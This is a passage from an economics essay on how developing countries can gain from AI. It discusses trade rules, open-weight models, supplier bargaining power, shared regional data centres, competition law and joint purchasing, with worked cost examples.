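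Governments can still pay for research and training, and many can raise their tariffs a good deal before reaching the ceilings they agreed to. Rules on government purchasing bind only the members that signed a separate agreement, which Brazil, China and India have not signed. A government outside that agreement could probably require a company selling it trains, or AI services for its hospitals, to train local engineers.

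Newer trade agreements can be stricter. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, generally stops governments from demanding a company's source code, or requiring it to keep its computers in the country, as a condition of doing business. Korinek and Stiglitz object that such provisions reflect the interests of large technology companies and got little public debate. Meanwhile, rich countries have gone back to industrial policy. In 2022 the United States set aside $39 billion to encourage companies to build chip factories there, a sum few developing countries could match even if the rules let them.

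The technology may now be a bigger obstacle than the law. Korean and Chinese engineers could take a foreign machine apart to see how it worked, but customers can't take apart a model that runs on the supplier's computers.

### What downloadable models change

Engineers can study an open-weight model and keep using it even if they fall out with its developer. Cerutti and colleagues see some hope in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced model at far lower cost than observers had thought possible, reportedly with fewer and less powerful chips. They conclude that poorer countries might still leapfrog, much as Kenya did with mobile payments.

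Open models also weaken a supplier's bargaining position. Any cloud company can offer the same model, so a customer who dislikes one company's price can move to another. In the bookkeeping example, *s* would fall towards zero and the price towards $10. The $10 would still go abroad if the data centre was abroad, but the country would lose much less than at a price of $69.40.

An open model would not help the shirt factories, because their competitors in every other country could download it too, and the retailer would get its saving sooner. Downloadable models therefore considerably weaken the objection about control but barely affect the one about market position. A country gains more from open models in its schools, clinics and government offices, where its own people get the benefit, than in industries where it competes on price.

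### What the critics would do instead

Industrial policy deals most directly with market position. Korinek and Stiglitz want poor countries to steer companies towards technologies that use more labour, and to develop farming and services because exporting cheap manufactured goods may stop working. One example is an AI service that advises small farmers on soil and weather, or helps them sell without a middleman. The shirt factories might get help with design and brands, so that they no longer sold something ten others could make. This requires a government that can choose industries for their promise rather than their political connections, and a badly governed country would waste the money.

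A regional data centre would give local developers some protection from foreign cloud companies. It makes sense for countries to share one because an idle data centre costs nearly as much as a busy one. Suppose 2,000 chips and their building cost $100 million and last five years, so they cost $20 million a year. If developers keep every chip busy, an hour on one chip costs about $1.14 before electricity and staff. If a single small country can use only a quarter of the capacity, each hour used costs about $4.57, and renting from a foreign company would probably be cheaper. Several countries together could fill the centre. They would still have to import the chips, so an export ban could stop them from replacing old ones, though it wouldn't stop those already installed from running.

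Competition law could reduce suppliers' bargaining power without anyone having to build a rival. Many technology companies are worth more than the annual output of the countries where they operate, so Korinek and Stiglitz propose a common competition authority for developing and emerging economies, modelled on what the European Union does for its members. It could require companies to let customers take their data elsewhere, or stop a dominant company from buying its competitors. The companies' home governments might treat its decisions as an attack on their industry, as the United States did when the EU investigated Google. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends that countries make sure their national systems work with several providers, which each country can do by itself. This is much cheaper than building a data centre and would help with the renewal problem.

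Wider exceptions to patent rules would help less with AI, where the main barriers are compute and secret methods, than they could with machinery, seeds and medicines. Korinek and Stiglitz want the whole system of intellectual property rebalanced in favour of developing countries. That would help a firm learning to make patented machines, as Korean firms once learned to make foreign drugs. It would do little for ten factories that only wanted to use the machines, because all ten would get them and none would gain an advantage over the others.

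Poor countries could also try to buy technology together. China's railway ministry got technology because foreign companies had nobody else in the country to sell to. A group of African governments that bought AI services for all their schools and clinics through one office could ask for local data centres, trained staff and the right to switch suppliers. The GIJI's designers did not give it this role, but an organisation that already brought poor countries together and employed its own experts could take it on. Its members would have to stay united, but a supplier could tempt the largest to leave with a better deal.
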